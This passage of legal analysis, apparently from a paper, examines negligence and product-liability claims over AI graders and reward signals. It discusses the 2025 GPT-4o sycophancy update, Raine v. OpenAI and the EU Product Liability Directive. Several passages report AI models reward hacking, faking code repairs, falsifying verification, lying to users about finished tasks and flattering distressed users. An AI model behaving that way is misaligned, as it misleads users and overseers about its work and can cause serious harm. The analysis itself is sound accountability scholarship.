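A designer who owes a duty of care must act as a reasonably prudent person in the same position would. In Choi's account, anyone who builds models should know the techniques in common use, and following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is too lax. The designer does not have to adopt cutting-edge research. By 2026, a firm could hardly justify never reading a sample of its model's highest-scoring attempts, but it could more easily justify not using the attribution method of Zhang and colleagues, which they had tested only on small models.

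Choi also considers the more lenient standard that courts apply to doctors. When a profession is divided, a practitioner who follows a recognised school of thought has taken enough care, even if most colleagues disagree. Choi thinks this may suit AI better while its methods are changing fast. The standard would make it harder to condemn one grader merely because another laboratory had built a stricter one.

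Under the ordinary standard, Mosk said that a risk is unreasonable when the likelihood and gravity of the danger outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. Lawyers often apply this idea to one missing precaution at a time, using a formula named after Judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Safety tests miss things, so P should include only the part of the probability that the test would remove.

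Suppose a firm is deciding whether to run one more evaluation before releasing a model. The figures here are invented. The evaluation costs $400,000 in staff time and computing, and the two-week delay costs another $800,000, so B is $1.2 million. If a dangerous reward hack reaches the public, the losses will be $60 million. The evaluation would catch 60% of such hacks, and the firm would fix whatever it caught. If the chance of a dangerous hack is 4%, the evaluation prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.6 × $60 million = $1.44 million. This is more than B, so skipping the evaluation would be careless.

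| What the firm knows before release | Chance of a dangerous hack | Expected loss prevented | Skipping the $1.2 million evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 4% | $1.44 million | Careless |
| Similar models have rarely caused trouble | 1% | $0.36 million | Reasonable |
| Expert testers have reported odd behaviour | 15% | $5.4 million | Careless |
| A cheaper review has found and fixed some problems | 2.8% | $1.01 million | Reasonable |

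The last row shows the case in which the firm starts at 4% and catches 30% of dangerous hacks by spending $50,000 to read high-scoring attempts. That review prevents an expected loss of $720,000, far more than it costs. But it also leaves fewer hacks for the full evaluation to find, so the full evaluation would then cost more than the loss it prevents. A plaintiff's lawyer who lists every test a firm skipped, and values each as if it were the only one, will therefore exaggerate how careless the firm was.

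OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and those warnings should have raised the company's estimate of P. A court would have to judge that estimate by what the company knew at the time. Even informed estimates can be far too low, as Williams and colleagues' forecast for GPT-5.4 was. A firm that underestimated a 4% risk by the same factor would have put it at about 0.2% and decided the evaluation wasn't worth the money. The jury would then have to decide whether a careful firm would have made the same mistake.

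The parties are also likely to dispute the cost of delay. The complaint in a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan notes similar allegations in many other complaints. If a plaintiff proved this, OpenAI could count some of the sales it would have lost by waiting as part of B, but jurors may not give much weight to a one-day lead.

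The developer holds most of the evidence about a grader, so the injured person may struggle to prove any of these figures. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model behaves egregiously, such as by urging a user to commit suicide, the behaviour itself should be enough to let a jury infer carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would make a claim against the firm easier, but would not help much in dividing the blame, because the inference is only that someone at the firm was careless. That could be whoever designed the grader, whoever skipped a test or whoever approved the release.

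### Would a careful choice have prevented the harm?

A plaintiff applying the but-for test has to compare the actual grader with the one a careful designer would have used. Comparing it with no grader at all would make every designer a cause of everything the model did. In the coding example, the careful alternative adds the reviewer, and training would then have favoured honest repair. Honest repairs fail 40% of the time, but the ones that fail also fail the tests, so the customer would have known not to install them.

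Courts normally require a plaintiff to show that each element of negligence is more likely than not. Suppose the firm in the table skipped only the $50,000 review. It was plainly careless, since the review would have prevented far more expected loss than it cost. Oddly, the injured person may still lose, because the review catches just 30% of dangerous hacks and so probably would not have prevented this one. If the firm had skipped the full evaluation instead, that evaluation's 60% catch rate would be enough to show causation.

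A firm could therefore escape liability for omitting many cheap, imperfect checks if a court considered each one separately. Three independent checks that each catch 30% of problems would together catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If a careful designer would have run all three, the plaintiff should ask what they would have caught together.

The judge in *Lemmon* could rely on common sense about what a speed display encourages young drivers to do. The parents also had a message sent from the car shortly before the crash, which Wardlaw called circumstantial evidence that the design had the alleged effect. A plaintiff suing over a grader will seldom have such intuitive evidence and will usually need the developer's training records.

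### How much the designer had to foresee

AI researchers had described reward hacking as a general hazard by 2016. That year OpenAI published the example of a boat-racing agent that circled, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Designers would have learned from such an example that an agent might exploit a score, but they would have learned little about harm to users.

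The warnings later became more specific. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had publicly linked thumbs-up ratings to sycophancy, and Ezell and colleagues had described models that cheated on tests. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that automated graders can encourage reward hacking and that human or AI feedback can reward sycophancy and manipulation. Companies had told METR about models "falsifying verification" and lying to users about whether they had finished a task, and METR inferred that training incentives were responsible. After that, a leading developer could hardly have been surprised that its model had found a way to trick its grader, even if it had not foreseen the particular trick.

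A surprising exploit does not usually defeat a claim. Choi writes that the precise manner of an injury is unimportant if the defendant should have foreseen its general nature. In *Weirum*, it was enough that the defendant could foresee young listeners racing and hurting someone. It did not have to foresee that two teenagers would miss a prize at a theatre and then force a car onto a divider near a particular exit.

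Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "The agent might cheat" leaves out who could get hurt. "The agent might recognise the random seeds and leave a payment fault in place" is so specific that almost no designer would have foreseen it. Choi's rule concerns the general nature of the harm, which here is customers relying on a repair that does not work. Any firm that sells software repairs should foresee that. A designer who trained a model only to play games would have a much better defence if someone later connected it to a bank.

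Surprise matters more when a court is deciding whether the designer was careless. But a designer who can be excused for missing a new trick may still have been careless in taking no general precautions against unknown ones. Such precautions include reading high-scoring attempts, hiding some tests from the model and releasing it to a few customers first.

Foreseeability can also discourage firms from investigating their graders, because an investigation creates evidence of what the firm knew. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage companies from studying and disclosing new risks. Courts can weaken this incentive by also treating dangers that a careful firm would have discovered as foreseeable, but they cannot remove it, because a danger is easier to prove when the company wrote it down.

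### When someone else's act breaks the chain

A designer who loses on all these points may still argue that a later, independent act caused the harm. RKO argued that it was entitled to assume drivers would obey the law. Mosk accepted this only where a defendant had no reason to anticipate the later conduct. If an act is dangerous because of how other people are likely to react, their reaction cannot excuse the person who provoked it.

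The model's choice of the shortcut is the most obvious candidate for such an act, since the designer never asked for it. Choi finds this argument weak. If a system's behaviour was too unpredictable to foresee, its developer is probably still responsible for releasing something so volatile without proper controls. The argument is weaker still when the grader rewarded the shortcut, because the designer would be blaming the model for a habit that the designer's own scoring had strengthened. Evidence that models sometimes recognise their exploits as unintended may affect whether the model deserves reproach, but it does not make those exploits less foreseeable to the designer. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California statute bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

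Developers can have a more persuasive argument when a human has intervened. Choi thinks it is strongest when another firm has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the model then misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Running the same request on the original model would help show whether the other firm's changes introduced the fault.

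Malicious users fall somewhere in between. Developers may say they could not foresee a prompt designed to hijack the system, but Choi points out that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. A designer whose grader rewarded obedience to any instruction, regardless of who wrote it, would find it especially hard to argue that such a prompt was unforeseeable.

### The choice to train the model at all

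In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that negligence has a more basic limitation. When a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil argues that a court would likewise ask whether an AI company had taken the usual precautions, and would probably ignore whether it should have trained and released such a poorly understood system. If OpenAI had completed all the standard tests and someone then bypassed the safeguards to run a scam, the company would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

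*Weirum* suggests that this is only partly true of graders. Besides asking whether KHJ had run its contest carefully, Mosk weighed the danger against the contest's entertainment and commercial value and concluded that this value could not justify it. A court could examine a scoring rule in the same way, because the designer chose it from several possible rules. It would be a much larger step for a jury to decide that a firm should never have trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning.

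Weil's solution is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. People who use dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the foreseeable harm that results from the danger, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil would treat frontier AI development the same way, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe and the best current practices may not be enough. This would matter most when a designer had done everything reasonable and the model still found a harmful exploit, because under negligence the victim would get nothing from the designer.

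Weil would also award punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a company had risked a catastrophe too large to insure. The company would pay for that risk as well as for the actual injury. This could work only if such accidents are common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 of them for each catastrophe, damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, the damages would probably be too small to deter the worst risks.

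Ramakrishnan replies that the existing rule is a poor fit. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use, and powerful models are spreading. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities would require courts to draw awkward lines, such as between finding flaws in complicated software and in simple software. It would also leave most of the failures discussed here, including flattery and fake repairs, to negligence.

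The deeper disagreement is about benefits. Suppose a firm expects to make $1 million from a model that will cause an expected $1.5 million of harm even after every worthwhile precaution. Under negligence, a careful firm doesn't pay for that harm, so it releases the model. Strict liability would make the firm pay and leave it with a $500,000 loss, so it doesn't release the model. If nobody else gains from the model, strict liability is better. But if the model also brings $2 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, strict liability prevents a release that would leave society $1.5 million better off.

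Weil expects the threat of liability to slow development only when the risks approach the benefits, since developers and their customers should otherwise be willing to pay. Ramakrishnan doubts this because a developer keeps only part of the value its model creates. A company that had to pay for every wrong diagnosis might make its model refuse medical questions, even if its answers helped far more people than they hurt. Advocates of strict liability have suggested public subsidies to make up for the value developers don't keep. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the company's reason to refuse each risky question, and that a subsidy precise enough to change it would be very hard to run.

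## Testing the trained model as a defective product

A designer who took every reasonable precaution when building a grader has a good defence to a negligence claim. The company that sold the model may still be liable under product liability law, where the injured person has to prove that the model was defective but not that anybody was careless. This approach can suit failures that come from training, because outsiders can examine a model's behaviour more easily than they can find out who chose the reward weights and why.

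Courts developed this strict form of liability in the mid-twentieth century, when people were buying mass-produced goods from factories they could not inspect. As Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most early cases concerned manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack in the glass. The bottle departed from its intended design, so the jury did not have to consider whether the design itself was good.

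A plaintiff might argue that a reward-hacking model also departs from its blueprint. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was sycophantic anyway. If a court accepted this argument, the plaintiff could win without discussing other possible designs. But every customer received the same weights, and the software carried out the training as OpenAI had configured it. A court would more likely treat the training settings, including the grader, as the blueprint, and the guidelines as a description of what the company hoped for. The dispute would then be about whether the design was defective.

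### Two ways to judge a design

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the suits over ChatGPT, rely on this test. The test works well for a faked repair to a hospital's infusion pump, because anyone would expect a repaired pump to deliver the right dose. It works less well for flattery, because people have no settled idea of how often a chatbot should agree with them.

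Under the *risk-benefit test*, which lawyers usually call risk-utility, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its advantages. Sharkey reports that most American courts now use some version of it for design claims. The Third Restatement's version also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey calls this version especially demanding and says few courts have adopted it.

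California matters most because its courts are hearing the largest group of ChatGPT cases. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either test. A plaintiff who chooses risk-benefit has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its danger. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to products that people can judge from everyday experience. A California plaintiff who blames an injury on a reward signal therefore doesn't have to build a safer model, but will have a much stronger case if they can cite one.

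The risk-benefit test resembles the Hand formula, and the two can lead to the same result. They differ when a firm made a sensible decision on poor information. The firm may have acted reasonably, but a California jury judges the design itself and can find it defective despite the firm's good faith.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely under current law to hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. His doubt seems more justified under the consumer-expectations test, since a jury applying the risk-benefit test already counts social usefulness in the product's favour.

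### What a safer reward would look like

When a car's fuel tank is in a dangerous place, the plaintiff can suggest moving it. A flaw that came from a reward signal has no such location in the finished model, but engineers can still change the mix of signals used to train the model.

Suppose a grader combines two scores for each answer. P comes from the main reward model, and T is the predicted chance that the user will click thumbs-up. The total is

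R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

where w is the weight given to the clicks. In this invented case, a candid answer has P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, while a flattering one has P = 0.5 and T = 0.9.

| Weight on clicks (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candour |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | Candour |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Candour, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattery |

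Flattery scores higher than candour once the weight w passes about 0.43. If the firm chose 0.5, the plaintiff could propose 0.2, which still lets users report bad answers. The firm could also have kept the weight at 0.5 and paid for a check on flattery. If the check caught half of the flattering answers, deducting just over 0.10 from the score of each one caught would have made candour score higher again.

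The developer can reply that a lower weight would have made the model worse at other things, because clicks also reveal answers that are wrong or useless. A plaintiff can't refute that with arithmetic, and most people can't afford a full retraining run. But the developer may already have the comparison. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments to training separately before combining them in an update. If OpenAI kept the results, a court could see how the model behaved without the disputed signal, including what it did worse.

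A safer design also costs little per user when a product has so many users. In spring 2025, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A hypothetical $5 million training run would have cost one cent per user. Any loss of quality would be a more serious drawback, because every user would notice it.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nobody programs a language model's individual answers, so a plaintiff may have no specific design feature to replace. The article quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. But a tyre maker can test which of two rubber compounds makes tyres burst more often without being able to predict which tyre will burst. A court can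 likewise compare how often models trained on two different rewards give dangerous answers without knowing why either model gave any particular answer.

Some alternative designs don't change the reward. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the Raine complaint, the parents claim that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests, including ones that would infringe copyright, and could shut down dangerous chats. The alternative a plaintiff chooses affects who takes the blame, both within a company and between companies. If a different reward would have prevented the injury, the evidence points to the grader's designer. If a shutdown rule would have prevented it, the evidence points to the deployer, and if an earlier version was safer, to whoever approved its replacement.

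### The GPT-4o update as evidence of a defect

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update describes one change of reward in unusual detail. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It trained each one with several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and consistent with its guidelines, and whether users liked them. OpenAI wrote that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

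The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI considered the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but clicks can also favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, though it had no evidence that this was common. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not report retraining the model without the new signal.

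The update then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the automated tests of behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs clicks, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. The company was therefore checking the update partly with the same kind of clicks it had just added to the reward. A model trained to win a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for users.

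OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the expert testers who had doubts about the update did not flag sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company gave more weight to users' positive response than to the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

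The most useful fact for a plaintiff trying to prove a defective design is that OpenAI already had a safer version. Its engineers could clearly build a less sycophantic GPT-4o, because the company had been running one the week before and could restore it in a day. The previous version may have lacked some of the update's improvements, but OpenAI clearly thought them worth giving up.

OpenAI's best reply under the risk-benefit test might be that users liked the update. That is some evidence of a benefit, but people can enjoy an answer without realising that it distorts the truth to please them. Their approval also came from brief use. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and a user who gets bad advice may not discover it until long after rating the answer.

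Some courts might not let a jury hear about the rollback. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove a defect, to avoid discouraging companies from making them. California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not cover strict liability claims, reasoning that a mass producer has enough reason to repair a dangerous product without it. Plaintiffs would therefore have a better chance of using the rollback as evidence in a California strict liability case.

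The account also partly supports a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce the change, and it later said that its release notes contained too little information. Someone who had relied on ChatGPT for months had no particular reason to think that its advice had become less trustworthy that Friday. But OpenAI could hardly have warned users of a change it had not noticed. The claim would be stronger for the period after Sunday, when OpenAI knew about the problem and many people were still using the updated model.

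None of this proves that the update injured anyone. A particular plaintiff would have to show that they had used the updated version, that it had answered them differently from the previous one, and that the difference had led to the harm. The rate of dangerous answers can help with the middle step. Suppose that rate rises from 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and that the update prevents none of the dangerous answers that the old version would have given. The share of dangerous answers due to the update is

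(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%

so a dangerous answer picked at random would probably not have occurred without it. If the rate had risen from 4 to 5, the share would be only 20%, and the plaintiff would need better evidence. Running the actual conversation many times on both versions would be more informative than either average.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the rollout began, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The version in service when he died was probably the one that OpenAI later restored as more balanced. His parents therefore have to prove a defect in GPT-4o as it was before the update. OpenAI's account helps them a little, since its remark about holding sycophancy in check suggests that the tendency was already present, and the company admits having discussed the risk. The account does not describe how strong the tendency was during the months when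 Raine was using ChatGPT.

### *Raine* and the coordinated cases

Raine was 16 and lived in California. He began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed his distress with it. After he died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors who they say helped rush the model out. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over the design and the lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds.

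The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's self-destructive thoughts, gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from telling his family. They call his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. They say OpenAI built GPT-4o to encourage psychological dependence by making it remember personal details, seem human, act more sycophantic, persistently try to prolong conversations and be available at all times. They also say the company's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations.

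They also object to two changes in OpenAI's rules. They allege that ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and the number of messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold.

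These changes may have affected the grader as well as the instructions. OpenAI says it considers agreement with its published guidelines when it sets rewards, so changing the guidelines may have changed which answers scored well. To show that this happened, the parents would need the training records. The increase in chats is weaker evidence, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules. Rerunning his conversations under the old and new rules would separate these explanations better than counting messages.

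The claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximise engagement also needs more proof. OpenAI has acknowledged rewarding answers that users like and looking at patterns of use in its A/B tests, but neither proves that it rewarded the model for keeping people talking. The design claim would be much stronger if the logs recorded such a reward. Even without one, the parents could still argue that rewarding approval had much the same effect on a lonely user.

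OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot about serious risk factors going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", and pointed to terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide.

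A weakness of the misuse defence is that manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. OpenAI says that its release process includes testing how models answer questions about suicide. A company that runs such tests will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a distressed user to ask. Whether a user's own conduct should reduce an award is a separate matter.

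The argument about causation is more substantial. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to tell what would have happened without the chatbot, though a product can contribute to a death that also has other causes. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they suggest both that the safeguards often worked and that the model repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. The jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral.

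No jury has yet had the chance to decide whether GPT-4o is a defective product. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* and the First County Bank suit. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and the bank opposed it. The order paused the cases until a single judge could take charge of them, and did not rule on the merits. In the coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), the plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The court can examine GPT-4o's design once for all the cases, but each plaintiff will still have to prove causation from a different set of conversations.

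The litigation has grown since then. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a separate wrongful-death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). At a July hearing, lawyers told the California judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental illness. If that is true, OpenAI could not use the defense it raised in *Raine*, where it pointed to earlier risk factors.

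As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling in the coordinated cases on the central question of whether GPT-4o was defective, or even whether it was a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### The suits by state attorneys general

The eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October 2026 represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that they filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had already sued in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

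The states' main allegation is that OpenAI promised the public, especially parents, that its products were safe, while those products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the states' material concerns agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

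A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death, so it can avoid the hardest part of the families' cases. But a win for the states would not necessarily establish a design defect, because a company can make false claims about a reasonably designed product.

The grader matters more to the states' argument that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes a mistake that its own monitoring revealed and that it reversed within days. A sycophantic model is consistent with both explanations, so to prove a deliberate strategy, the states would need something like an internal document showing that staff chose a reward because it made users dependent.

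### Is a chatbot a service, or speech?

OpenAI may be able to avoid the design tests. Strict liability applies to products, and in its filings in the coordinated cases the company calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. American courts have also usually treated software as a service.

Sharkey traces the exemption for services to judges' reluctance to impose strict liability on doctors, accountants and other professionals, whose work depends on human judgement. That reasoning fits a chatbot's reply poorly, because no professional considers the user's problem before the answer appears, and the company provides the same trained model to millions of people. Sharkey wants courts to ask instead whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That test would cover leading chatbots, but whether something counts as a product would then depend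 on how dangerous it is, which is much of what the court has to decide at trial.

In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform as a whole was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge in a social media case took a narrower approach and asked whether each disputed feature was a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court in Florida let design claims against a chatbot app proceed so long as the alleged defect lay in the app's design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). A claim about a reward signal fits this approach fairly well, because the company chose the signal once, before any user began a conversation.

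The objection that a model's output is speech is harder to answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, partly because doing so would threaten free expression. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A coding agent's faked repair is clearly in the same category as the charts, but a conversation about whether life has meaning looks much more like the book.

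Plaintiffs can reduce this difficulty by describing the defect without condemning any particular opinion. For example, they could use Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy, which is agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. An expert could ask the model the same factual questions with and without a hint of what the user believes, and measure how often the hint changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The test would be the same for any political or religious view. It would not help a plaintiff whose complaint is that the chatbot expressed a bleak philosophy it would have offered to anyone.

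The company could still argue that any safer reward would change its model's output, so a court that required one would be regulating speech. A plaintiff could reply that the court would be awarding compensation for a flaw in how the model selects its answers. Neither description is obviously wrong. In *Garcia*, the judge said only that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

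### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has answered part of this question by legislation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly covers software, and its introductory recitals mention AI systems and software supplied through the cloud or as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT would therefore be little help as a defence in Europe. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

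The older law still governs older products, but a major update can bring one under the new rules. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new from the time of the modification, and software updates or an AI system's continued learning can cause such a modification. If a company retrained an existing chatbot in 2027 with a new reward that seriously changed its risks, the new rules would probably apply to the retrained chatbot.

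The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, from what counts as a product. A company might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information. But under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. European courts will have to decide whether a harmful answer is more like the contents of an e-book or a software malfunction.

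The *manufacturer* is liable first, which includes anyone who develops a product or markets it under their own name. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. A firm that retrained someone else's model with its own grader could therefore be liable as its manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

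Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to learn after release. The plaintiff does not have to prove that an alternative design existed. A better product does not by itself make another one defective, so a plaintiff could not win merely by showing that the developer later found a safer mix of rewards.

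Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customer whose payments were misdirected could not claim. Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability, but national courts may reduce an award when the injured person was partly at fault.

The rules on evidence could matter most in cases about graders. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A claimant might ask for the weight of each reward signal, the scores of the disputed answers and the results of tests before release.

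Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive tells courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
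| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer that something went wrong without examining its data. That example resembles an obvious malfunction, but ordinary flattery is less obvious, so a claimant would more often rely on technical complexity. Under the recitals, a person claiming over an AI system need not explain how the system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, so a transcript and a later injury may not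 be enough.

A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to read the research. The test also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which for a chatbot on the company's own servers may last until the company withdraws it. The defence would be weak for a fault like the one in April 2025, which OpenAI discovered after two days of watching people use the model, but stronger for a new reward hack that no available test could reveal.

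Even then, the outcome may depend on the country. Finland and Luxembourg denied manufacturers this defence under the 1985 law, and the new directive lets member states keep such rules. A developer that could not have discovered a flaw in its reward might therefore owe nothing in one country and full compensation in another for the same answer.

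## Assigning a share to data curators, raters and benchmark authors

People outside the company that sells a model often build much of its grader, although the company is the obvious target for a claim. A reward model reproduces the preferences of whoever rated the answers, and a test suite passes any fault its author forgot to check for.

This material comes mainly from four groups. Paid raters compare answers under written instructions. Users click on answers, and developers turn the clicks into data. Specialist firms sell tasks and test environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent practises and software scores the result. Researchers publish benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Users and benchmark authors usually earn nothing from the training and may not know about it.

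### What raters reward

The best-known early evidence came from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model then estimated how well each feature predicted the winner. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

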